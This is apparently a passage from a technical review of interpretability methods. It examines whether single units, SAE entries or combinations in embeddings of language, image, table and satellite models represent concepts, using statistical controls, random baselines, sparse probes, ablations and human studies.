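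The table lists the null hypothesis for each method. Rejecting it is not enough to show that a unit represents a concept.

| Method | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| New examples | The chosen unit has an AUROC of 0.5 for the concept | That the unit tracks the concept and not something that accompanies it |
| Shuffled labels | The labels are unrelated to every unit | That the unit does better than a random direction |
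| Mann–Whitney test | The unit's values are distributed alike with and without the concept | That the match is strong or exclusive, or, after a search, that it isn't luck |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Each tested unit, taken alone, is unrelated to the concept | Which of the accepted matches are the false ones |
| Random directions | The unit is no different from a randomly drawn direction | That the label is the right one |
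| Randomised network | Training made no difference to the score | That the trained unit does better than other directions in the same network |

### Grandmother cells in a model for tables

Neuroscientists use the term "grandmother cell" for a neuron that responds to a single concept, such as one's grandmother. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* looks for such neurons in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. The tables described visits to a hospital emergency department, and the concepts were diagnostic codes. TabPFN has 12 layers of 192 units, or N = 2,304 units.

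To measure saliency, the study ranks all units for each code by mutual information, which measures how much a unit's value reveals about whether the code applies. A unit's surprisal for a code is −log p, where p is the share of all units whose mutual information is at least as high as its own. The top unit has a surprisal of log 2304 = 7.74, and a unit in the middle has 0.69. A unit's selectivity for a code is its surprisal for that code divided by the sum of its surprisals for all codes. For example, a unit with surprisals of 6, 1 and 1 for three codes has a selectivity of 0.75 for the first.

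The null hypothesis is that units and concepts are exchangeable, meaning that no unit favours any concept and no concept favours any unit. Under this assumption, a selectivity of at least s has probability (1 − s)^(C−1), where C is the number of codes. The study takes the smaller of the p-values for surprisal and selectivity and multiplies it by 2NC to correct for multiple comparisons.

With this correction, surprisal can never be significant by itself. The smallest share a unit can have is 1/N, and multiplying it by 2NC gives 2C, which is always above 1. This is reasonable, since some unit must rank first for every code, even in pure noise. Significance depends entirely on selectivity, as the paper acknowledges.

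The researchers looked for the most salient and selective pair of unit and concept in each of four prediction tasks, and two of the four pairs were statistically significant. In the task of predicting transfer to intensive care, a unit in layer 12 had a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital malformations (p = 0.000002). In the hospital admission task, a unit in layer 8 had a selectivity of 0.62 for transport accidents (p = 0.006). The other two pairs had selectivities of 0.53 and 0.30, and the pair with 0.30 had the highest possible surprisal and a p-value of 1.00. Most units were neither salient nor selective, and the researchers concluded that they had found no true grandmother cells.

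Even the two successes depend on the exchangeability assumption, which probably fails in a way that favours them. Some units carry little information about patients, so they rank low for most codes. If such a unit happens to rank high for one code, its selectivity is large because its other surprisals are small. The formula treats the low ranks as independent, so it underestimates how often this pattern occurs by chance. A better test would be to shuffle the patients' codes as whole rows and repeat the search, because this would preserve the correlations among units and among codes.

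### Replacing learned parts with random ones

In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to emotional scenes. They had used the standard analysis of the time, without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result in BERT, a language model, with its weights replaced by random numbers. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in its hidden layers correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05.

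Correcting for multiple tests should remove those correlations. Alain and Bengio found that random layers can preserve information about their input, so the correction might not remove another result from the same network, in which a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network and on randomly rotated embeddings.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, apply this kind of control to SAEs. The team trained ordinary SAEs and three versions with restrictions on the encoder matrix E or on the decoder matrix D, whose columns are the entries' directions:

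- The frozen decoder keeps the columns of D at random values and trains only the encoder.
- The frozen encoder keeps E random and learns the activation thresholds and D.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each column of D move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at or above 0.8.

The table gives results for SAEs with 73,728 entries, about 160 of them active at a time, on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. The probe uses only the best single entry for each concept. The editing score is higher when changing entries alters one fact, such as a city's country, without changing others.

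| | Variance explained | Accuracy of one-entry probe | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In a separate test, a language model described each entry from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. Accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder. For the frozen encoder, only about 30% of entries scored above 0.7.

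Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs. None of the three baselines comes close on every measure, and the closest one differs from measure to measure. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction learned in training, while two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

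The frozen encoder is the most useful comparison for single units, since each of its entries is a random direction with a threshold. The best of them still reached 0.64 on the probe, where guessing gives 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of entries, some will match a concept by chance. Unlike matches that come from luck in the choice of images, these will hold on new images, because some of the random directions do point partly towards the concept.

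The team also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct an embedding fairly well without finding the directions that produced it.

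The team compared pictures that activated trained and random SAEs for CLIP's image encoder. Some trained entries in layers 3 and 9 were clearer than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were just as ambiguous. The team made these comparisons by eye and reported no scores.

### Sparse codes for satellite images

A similar control changes the meaning of a result about self-supervised embeddings of the Earth's surface. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) studied AlphaEarth, which represents each 10-metre pixel of satellite imagery as 64 numbers, and Tessera, which uses 128. Tessera's developers trained it with Barlow Twins. For the two views of each pixel, they used two random selections of the cloud-free dates on which satellites observed it.

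Benson and colleagues gathered the classes of 14 published maps into 20 concept groups, such as water, forest and cropland. They scored each unit on up to 2,500 pixels of a class and an equal number of pixels outside it. A unit counts as matching a group if its AUROC for any class in the group is at least 0.65, or at most 0.35, since low values of a unit can also mark a class. With the full 2,500 pixels on each side, chance in the sampling would almost never produce such a score. The table also covers two other satellite models, OlmoEarth and MMEarth.

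| Embedding | Groups matched by a typical raw unit | Groups matched by a typical PCA component | SAE entries matching at most one group | The same with a frozen random decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth | 12 | 9 | 88% | 89% |
| Tessera | 9 | 4 | 93% | 97% |
| OlmoEarth | 7 | 2 | 94% | 92% |
| MMEarth | 6 | 3 | 98% | 98% |

Raw units clearly respond to many kinds of land, and SAE entries look far more specific. But SAEs with random directions look just as specific, so learning the directions can't be the reason. Benson and colleagues attribute this to sparsity. For an entry that is either on or off, the AUROC depends only on the difference between the share of positive examples where it is on and the share of negative examples where it is on, as it did for the signs in *Bag of Dims*.

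To reach 0.65, an entry must be active on a share of the class's pixels at least 0.3 higher than its share of other pixels, so it must be active on at least 30% of the class. With 16 of 1,024 entries active per pixel, an average entry is active on only 1.6% of pixels. Most entries therefore can't match any broad group, whatever they represent. Of AlphaEarth's SAE entries, 88% match at most one group, but this consists of 80% that match none and only 8% that match exactly one. In a code made of sparse random noise, nearly 100% of entries would match at most one group.

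Raw units also separated groups better than SAE entries did. When the researchers picked the most specific match for each of 13 groups, the average AUROC was 0.84 for raw units and 0.75 for SAE entries. The next table gives the number of map classes that at least one unit, component or entry matched. On AlphaEarth, 159 classes had enough pixels to score.

| | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| Raw units | 147 | 127 |
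| PCA | 143 | 123 |
| ICA | 128 | 94 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 114 | 122 |
| Best of three trained SAEs | 126 | 98 |
| SAE with frozen random decoder | 110 | not measured |

None of the three standard ways of choosing new axes covered more classes than the raw units. ICA might have done best if the concepts were independent sources mixed linearly into the embedding, but land types are hardly independent. The comparison doesn't include random rotations, so it doesn't show whether the raw units cover more classes than random axes would.

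Learning the directions did help in other ways. The best trained SAE left 2.7% of AlphaEarth's variance unexplained, against 22% for the frozen decoder. Trained entries also scored slightly higher on a measure of how much the images that activate an entry resemble one another. Raw units, PCA and ICA scored about 0.26, the score of an entry that is equally active everywhere. The frozen decoder reached 0.44, and trained SAEs reached 0.46 to 0.47. Random directions gave at least 83% of the improvement on AlphaEarth and about 65% on Tessera.

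The Clarity score that Qin and colleagues used for Sparse CLIP is based on the same idea, and they did not compare Sparse CLIP with a random code of equal sparsity. The class consistency results for NCL lack this comparison too. Some of the apparent clarity of embeddings trained to be sparse may come from the zeros alone. Scoring a random projection, with a threshold set to produce as many zeros, would show how much.

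### Real matches with the wrong concept

A match between a unit and a concept can pass every test for chance and still be labeled with the wrong concept. Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a model for chest X-rays that seems to detect cloudy areas in the lungs but responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images.

Suppose two hospitals supply equally many X-rays, and 80% of those from hospital A show cloudy lungs, compared with 20% from hospital B. A unit that is 1 on every image from A and 0 on every image from B has an AUROC of 0.8 for cloudy lungs. It will also score 0.8 on new images from the same hospitals, well above its score with shuffled labels. But within either hospital its AUROC is 0.5. Scoring the unit separately for each hospital, or shuffling labels only within hospitals, would show that it tracks the hospital rather than cloudy lungs, but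 both checks require a record of which hospital each image came from.

Location has a similar effect in satellite images. Climate and vegetation change gradually across the map, so any compact region will contain mostly one type. One of AlphaEarth's SAE entries, learned without labels, seemed to match tropical rainforest. Of the 2,000 places that activated it most, 80% had a rainforest climate, compared with about 5% of all places. Benson and colleagues divided all forest among up to six entries and compared the result with 50 random divisions into compact regions of the same sizes. The entries did not agree with maps of vegetation and ecosystems significantly better than the random regions did (p = 0.14 and 0.31).

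Some concepts also occur together in nature. Benson and colleagues note that peat soils usually lie in wetlands, so a unit that matches both groups may be responding to one thing. Counting the groups each raw unit matches therefore somewhat overstates how mixed the units are.

### When another model supplies the labels

People have labelled only a small part of what images can show, so many researchers use a model such as CLIP to do the labelling. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) explains that CLIP-Dissect gives each neuron the single concept whose scores correlate most strongly with the neuron's activity. CLIP-Dissect labelled one neuron "inn indoor scene", which describes a whole image, but a neuron may respond to only part of an image. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* warns that methods of this kind add a second model that is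 itself hard to explain.

When a model supplies the concept labels, a match measures agreement between two models. Random labelling mistakes mostly move the scores towards chance. Oikarinen and colleagues tested with false labels added at random, but a real model's mistakes follow patterns, and such mistakes can create matches.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show boats, and the labelling model also marks 100 empty harbours as "boat". A unit that is active only on the empty harbours has a true AUROC of 0.44 for boats, slightly worse than chance. Against the model's labels, its AUROC is 0.75, because it is active on half of the 200 images labelled "boat" and on nothing else. Testing the unit on new images would give a similarly wrong score, because the model would mislabel their harbours too. A person who looked at the images that activated the unit would see that none contained a boat.

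## How much do single units carry compared with combinations?

A unit can match a concept on new images and beat random directions, yet carry only a small part of the embedding's information about that concept. If the best unit has an AUROC of 0.80, it captures nearly all of that information when a probe on all units reaches 0.82, but much less when the probe reaches 0.99. To measure performance between one unit and all of them, researchers fit probes limited to a few units and see how the score rises as they allow more.

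### Probes that use only k units

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe with at most k non-zero weights. With k = 1 it puts a threshold on a single unit, and with k equal to the number of units it is an ordinary linear probe. For any smaller k, its score depends on the choice of axes for the embedding space.

Suppose a concept corresponds exactly to one direction w of length 1, in an embedding of 2,048 uncorrelated units with equal variance. If we number the units from the largest weight to the smallest, ignoring signs, the best combination of k units has a correlation with the concept of

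√(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ²).

The table gives this correlation for a concept that has its own unit, for one spread evenly over eight units, and for one whose direction is random relative to the axes.

| Units allowed | Own unit | Eight units | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

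For the random direction, even the best 256 units capture only half of the concept's variance. Real units are correlated, so one unit can partly substitute for another, and real curves usually rise sooner.

Finding the best k units is hard because there are more than 10²¹ ways to choose eight units from 2,048. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) fitted a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights and refitted it, repeating this until few neurons remained. For very small sets, they also used a slower algorithm that finds the best set among the neurons that pass an initial screening.

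### Curves for language models

Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to detect over 100 concepts from the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, reducing k, the number of neurons a probe could use, from 256 to 1. The concepts included parts of speech, programming languages and the occupations of famous people. The effect of reducing k on probe performance varied by concept.

Whole-text properties, such as being in French or in the programming language Go, often seemed to have a dedicated neuron in the middle layers, but compound words such as "social security" did not. Many single neurons separated a compound almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of its two words, which gives a near-perfect score at k = 1. But the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases in a wider range of text. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly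 from all other word combinations, because each neuron responded to different unrelated phrases. The score at k = 1 therefore depends heavily on the negative examples.

Representations became sparser on average as models grew, but those of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models sometimes split a concept. A small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. The best single neuron for "capital letters" then detects them less well in the larger model.

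A curve that starts low and rises quickly may therefore mean that the concept is in superposition across neurons that each mean several things, or that it is a union of narrower concepts that each have a clear neuron. "Athlete" could be the sum of neurons for footballers, baseball players and other athletes, just as "dog" is a sum of breed units in the ideal NCL embedding. Researchers can look for a union by checking which neurons are active together, since a union needs only one active neuron at a time. This check fails for a concept such as "living female footballer", which could combine three clear neurons that are all active at once.

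These are hidden neurons, not the outputs that people use as embeddings. In the residual stream, Nalagatla found an average AUROC across 175 word categories of 0.77 to 0.84 for the best single unit and 0.975 to 0.993 for a pattern of hundreds of units.

### Curves for image models

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested how well single hidden MLP units and combinations of them identify 100 image classes in a vision transformer. For each class, it ranked the units and fitted the probes on half of the images, then scored them on the other half. In the early blocks, the best single unit had an average AUROC of 0.782, and eight units together reached 0.884, which closed almost half of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Each half had only about 25 images per class, so the ranking was noisy and may have missed the best unit.

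The study was mainly about pruning, which sets weights to zero. Removing 70% of the weights lowered the best unit's score slightly, to 0.766 or 0.759 depending on the method, while eight units together did as well as before. A change in the best unit's score can therefore be a poor measure of whether the class is still easy to decode.

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) tested randomly chosen units, rather than the best ones, in image networks trained with labels. For a ResNet-50, a probe on a random 10% of the 2,048 output units reached at least 90% of the accuracy of a probe on all of them, both on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of 37 pet breeds. Reaching that level took half of the units on CIFAR-100 and 80% on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. Nanda and colleagues suggest that these two datasets needed more units because they have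 more classes. When accuracy fell, most of the loss was in a few classes.

SimCLR shows similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues kept a random quarter of the units in its projector output, it lost only 0.6 points. This redundancy doesn't imply that single units are meaningful, because a random direction in a redundant embedding will also carry some information about most concepts.

However, Nanda and colleagues found that probes on a random set of units did clearly better than probes on the same number of random directions. The two would do equally well if the axes were arbitrary, so this rotation test is evidence that the native axes matter for small groups of units. Some of the gap could arise because mixing units with very different variances can make a probe harder to train. The networks were also trained with labels and had a ReLU before the output, so the result does not carry over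 to every self-supervised encoder.

### Good probes and good rankings

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, warn that a sparse-probe curve doesn't separate the quality of the probe from the quality of the ranking used to choose the units. Badly chosen units can score well, or the right ones badly, depending on how strong the probe is.

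They separated these effects in multilingual BERT, a self-supervised language model whose hidden layers have 768 units. The concepts were grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender in nine languages. They compared three ways of ranking units:

- The linear ranking fits an ordinary probe and orders units by the size of their weights.
- The Gaussian ranking models the units' values with bell curves and adds whichever unit helps this model most.
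- The probeless ranking orders units by how much their average value differs between, say, masculine and feminine words.

Antverg and Belinkov then tested both the linear and the Gaussian probe with every ranking of units, plus reversed and random ones. In almost half the 156 combinations of language, property and layer, the proper rankings beat the random one, which beat the reversed ones. In the others, one probe with a random or reversed ranking could beat the other probe with its own best ranking. For example, the Gaussian probe sometimes did well on poorly chosen units because it memorised which words had which label.

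For small sets of units, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. A researcher who used only the linear method would have concluded that grammar is spread across more units than it is. Comparing several rankings with the same probe reduces this risk, and a control task with random labels shows whether the probe is memorising.

The probeless ranking also put many of the same units at the top for related concepts. Of the 100 top units for number in Spanish, 70 were also among the top 100 for number in French, compared with 13 expected by chance. This overlap is good evidence that the two languages share a direction for number, but not that the individual units are meaningful, because a shared direction would still have the same large weights in both languages if the axes were rotated.

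### Information that the model uses

A probe can find information in a model's units that the model doesn't use. Antverg and Belinkov tested what multilingual BERT uses by changing the top-ranked units and having the later layers predict the word. Ideally, changing the tense units turns "makes" into "made" without affecting the rest of the meaning.

Setting units to zero did very little. In most cases, they could zero about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without raising the error rate. Shifting the units was much more effective. To change a word from value a to value b of a property, they replaced each selected unit hᵢ with

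hᵢ + αᵢ (qᵢ(b) − qᵢ(a)),

where qᵢ(a) is the unit's average over words with value a. The factor αᵢ was 8 for the top-ranked unit and smaller for the others.

For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 units made 49% of the predictions wrong, and 37% of all predictions were the right word with the wrong gender. Setting the same 50 units to zero made 1% of the predictions wrong and never changed the gender. The shift results show that the model uses gender information from some of these units. But the shift moved the top unit by eight times the normal gap between masculine and feminine words, so the experiment doesn't show that the 50 units determine gender in ordinary text.

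The probeless ranking was usually best at finding units that changed the output, although probes generally did worse with the units it selected. For English tense, the effect of changing its top-ranked units levelled off after 30 units. By this measure, a grammatical property depends on tens of the 768 units rather than on a single one.

### Does removing the best unit remove the concept?

Gurnee and colleagues tested how much Pythia language models depend on single neurons by setting them to zero at every position in a text. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, zeroing a neuron that responds to French raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and hardly affected other text. In the largest, which has about 524,000 neurons, the increase was only 0.2%.

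Neither figure measures whether the concept is gone, because Gurnee and colleagues did not fit a new probe to the remaining neurons. Removing a unit can be harmless even if its score is high. For example, if two units both match "French" perfectly, each has an AUROC of 1, and the concept can still be fully decoded from one after the other is removed.

Changing a unit's value can have a larger effect than removing it. The number of units that must be changed varies, however. One or two were enough to steer descriptions with Sparse CLIP, while Nalagatla had to reverse hundreds, so steering results from one embedding don't reliably predict results for another.

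### Predicting clusters from concepts

Ordinary probes predict one concept at a time from the embedding. Laina and colleagues reverse the direction and predict the embedding from all the concepts together. Their method, quantized reverse probing, has three steps:

1. Sort the embeddings of ImageNet photographs into 1,000 clusters of nearby points.
2. Label each photograph with many concepts, including objects, scenes, materials and textures. Classifiers trained on other datasets supply most of the labels.
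3. Train a linear model to predict each photograph's cluster from its labels, and test it on other photographs.

The score estimates the mutual information between clusters and labels,

I = H(cluster) − H(cluster | labels),

where H measures uncertainty. It is high if knowing the labels leaves little doubt about the cluster. Laina and colleagues report a normalised version.

This method can detect combinations. Suppose an embedding has one cluster for red apples, another for green apples and another for red cars. The linear model can give the red apple cluster a weight of 1 for "red" and 1 for "apple". A red apple then scores 2, while a green apple or a red car scores 1. The embedding therefore counts as representing "red apple" even if no direction in it separates red things from everything else. In the earlier example of four clusters of coloured shapes, where a linear probe for colour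 was at chance, the reverse probe would succeed completely.

The ranking of self-supervised models correlated strongly with the usual ranking from linear probes, but there were some clear differences. The table gives results for ResNet-50 encoders. PCL and OBoW both use clusters in training.

| Model | Linear probe accuracy | Reverse probing score |
|---|---|---|
| PCL-v2 | 67.6% | 68.9 |
| SimCLR | 69.7% | 65.6 |
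| OBoW | 73.8% | 71.5 |
| MoCo-v3 | 74.6% | 71.5 |
| DINO | 75.3% | 68.7 |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 68.8 |

PCL-v2 scored slightly higher than DINO and SwAV, although its probe accuracy was almost eight points lower. For SwAV, longer training raised probe accuracy from 73.9% to 75.3% but didn't improve the reverse score. Laina and colleagues conclude that methods with a clustering step tend to be more interpretable. The score relies on clusters, so it may also favour embeddings that fall into neat groups. A ResNet-50 trained with labels scored 83.2, but it had an advantage because the concepts included the ImageNet classes it had learned.

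Some combinations were easy to name. Two MoCo-v2 clusters each contained French horns, and the model distinguished them much better when given labels for people. Probably one cluster showed the instrument being played and the other did not, a distinction that ImageNet's single label per image doesn't record.

Reverse probing measures the embedding as a whole, so it reveals nothing about individual units. The clusters depend only on distances between embeddings, and rotating the embedding space changes the units but preserves those distances. A model could therefore rank first even if people couldn't name what any of its units represents.

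### What people recognise in units and directions

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people find single units or learned directions easier to understand. They recruited 481 people and analysed the answers of 392. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or direction and nine that did not, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

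The units came from ResNet-50 and VGG16, an older convolutional network, both trained with labels. For each of 80 units per network, the team took the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to find ten directions in the unit's layer. They paired each unit with the direction that was most often the strongest on those images. The method has a similar aim to SAEs, but these directions are not SAE features. In later experiments, the contrasting images came from similar categories, so that participants couldn't succeed just by recognising a broad category such as monkeys.

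| Experiment | Single units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People always did better with directions, which combine units, than with single units, and the gap grew in deeper layers. But even with single units, they did far better than guessing. In the two experiments with similar categories, single units gave most of the improvement over 50% that directions gave.

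The directions combined many units. On a scale where 1 means a single unit and 0 means equal weight on every unit, they averaged 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 256 units, a direction with equal weights on 100 of them would score 0.40. The team did not test random directions, so the results don't show whether native units are easier to understand than rotated ones. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also favours combinations, specifically the principal components of an AlexNet trained with labels.

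The choice between units and directions also affected the comparison between networks. ResNet-50 and VGG16 did not differ significantly in interpretability when measured with single units, but ResNet-50 was 3.6 points ahead when measured with directions.

### Self-supervised and supervised models compared

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) later found in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people could rule out one answer in this kind of task from the contrasting images alone. When they replaced the strongly activating images with uninformative ones, people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Scores for different models therefore start from different baselines.

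The new study used two other tasks. Participants saw nine images that activated a feature, heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic image that activated it strongly. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new image. Others described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers 377 people and about 13,400 answers.

The main experiment used only SAE features, not native units. The team trained an SAE on the last layer of each of six vision transformers and selected the features that mattered most for classifying a fixed set of ImageNet photographs. In the table, a location score of 50 is chance, and agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of a feature were.

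| Model | Training | Location score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The supervised ViT-B beat all four models trained without class labels, which are about the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they located them less accurately than other models' features and agreed less about what they were. A feature can therefore seem clear to one person without having a meaning that others would recognise, which is another reason to distrust labels based on one researcher's inspection of top images.

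The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-supervision, because the models also differ in their training data. DINOv3's location score is much closer to that of the smaller supervised model than to DINOv2's. Selecting features that matter for ImageNet classes may also favour models trained on those labels. Models whose features were active in smaller regions of an image tended to have higher location scores (a rank correlation of 0.91 across the six models), and DINOv3's training encourages local features. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* compared models from one family and found that DINOv2 became significantly easier to interpret after training on human judgments of similarity.

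The appendix of *Capability ≠ Interpretability* describes a pilot in which 80 DINOv2 neurons scored 0.556 on average. If these were native units scored on the same scale as DINOv2's SAE features, they were barely above the chance level of 0.5, while the SAE features scored 0.71. But the main text calls the 80 items "features", so this is weak evidence for a large gap between native units and SAE features.

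### Three scores for the same concepts

The missing measurement is simple. For each concept and each embedding, researchers could report the held-out AUROC of the best unit, of the best k units for a range of k, and of a probe on all units. They would need to choose the units on one set of images, fit the probes on another and score everything on a third. A useful summary is the share of the full probe's advantage over chance that one unit provides:

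(A₁ − 0.5) / (A_all − 0.5),

where A₁ is the AUROC of the best unit and A_all that of the full probe. Nalagatla's averages for language models would give a share between 55% and 72%, with the pattern of signs in place of a full probe.

Drawing the same curves for randomly rotated embeddings would extend the rotation test from single units to small groups and show how quickly any advantage of the native axes disappears as k grows.

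Refitting the full probe without the best unit would show whether other units carry the same information. Including narrower concepts, such as dog breeds alongside "dog", would show whether a concept that needs many units is a mixture or a sum of clear parts. SimCLR's ResNet-50 encoder would again be a good place to start, because the views differ on its units.
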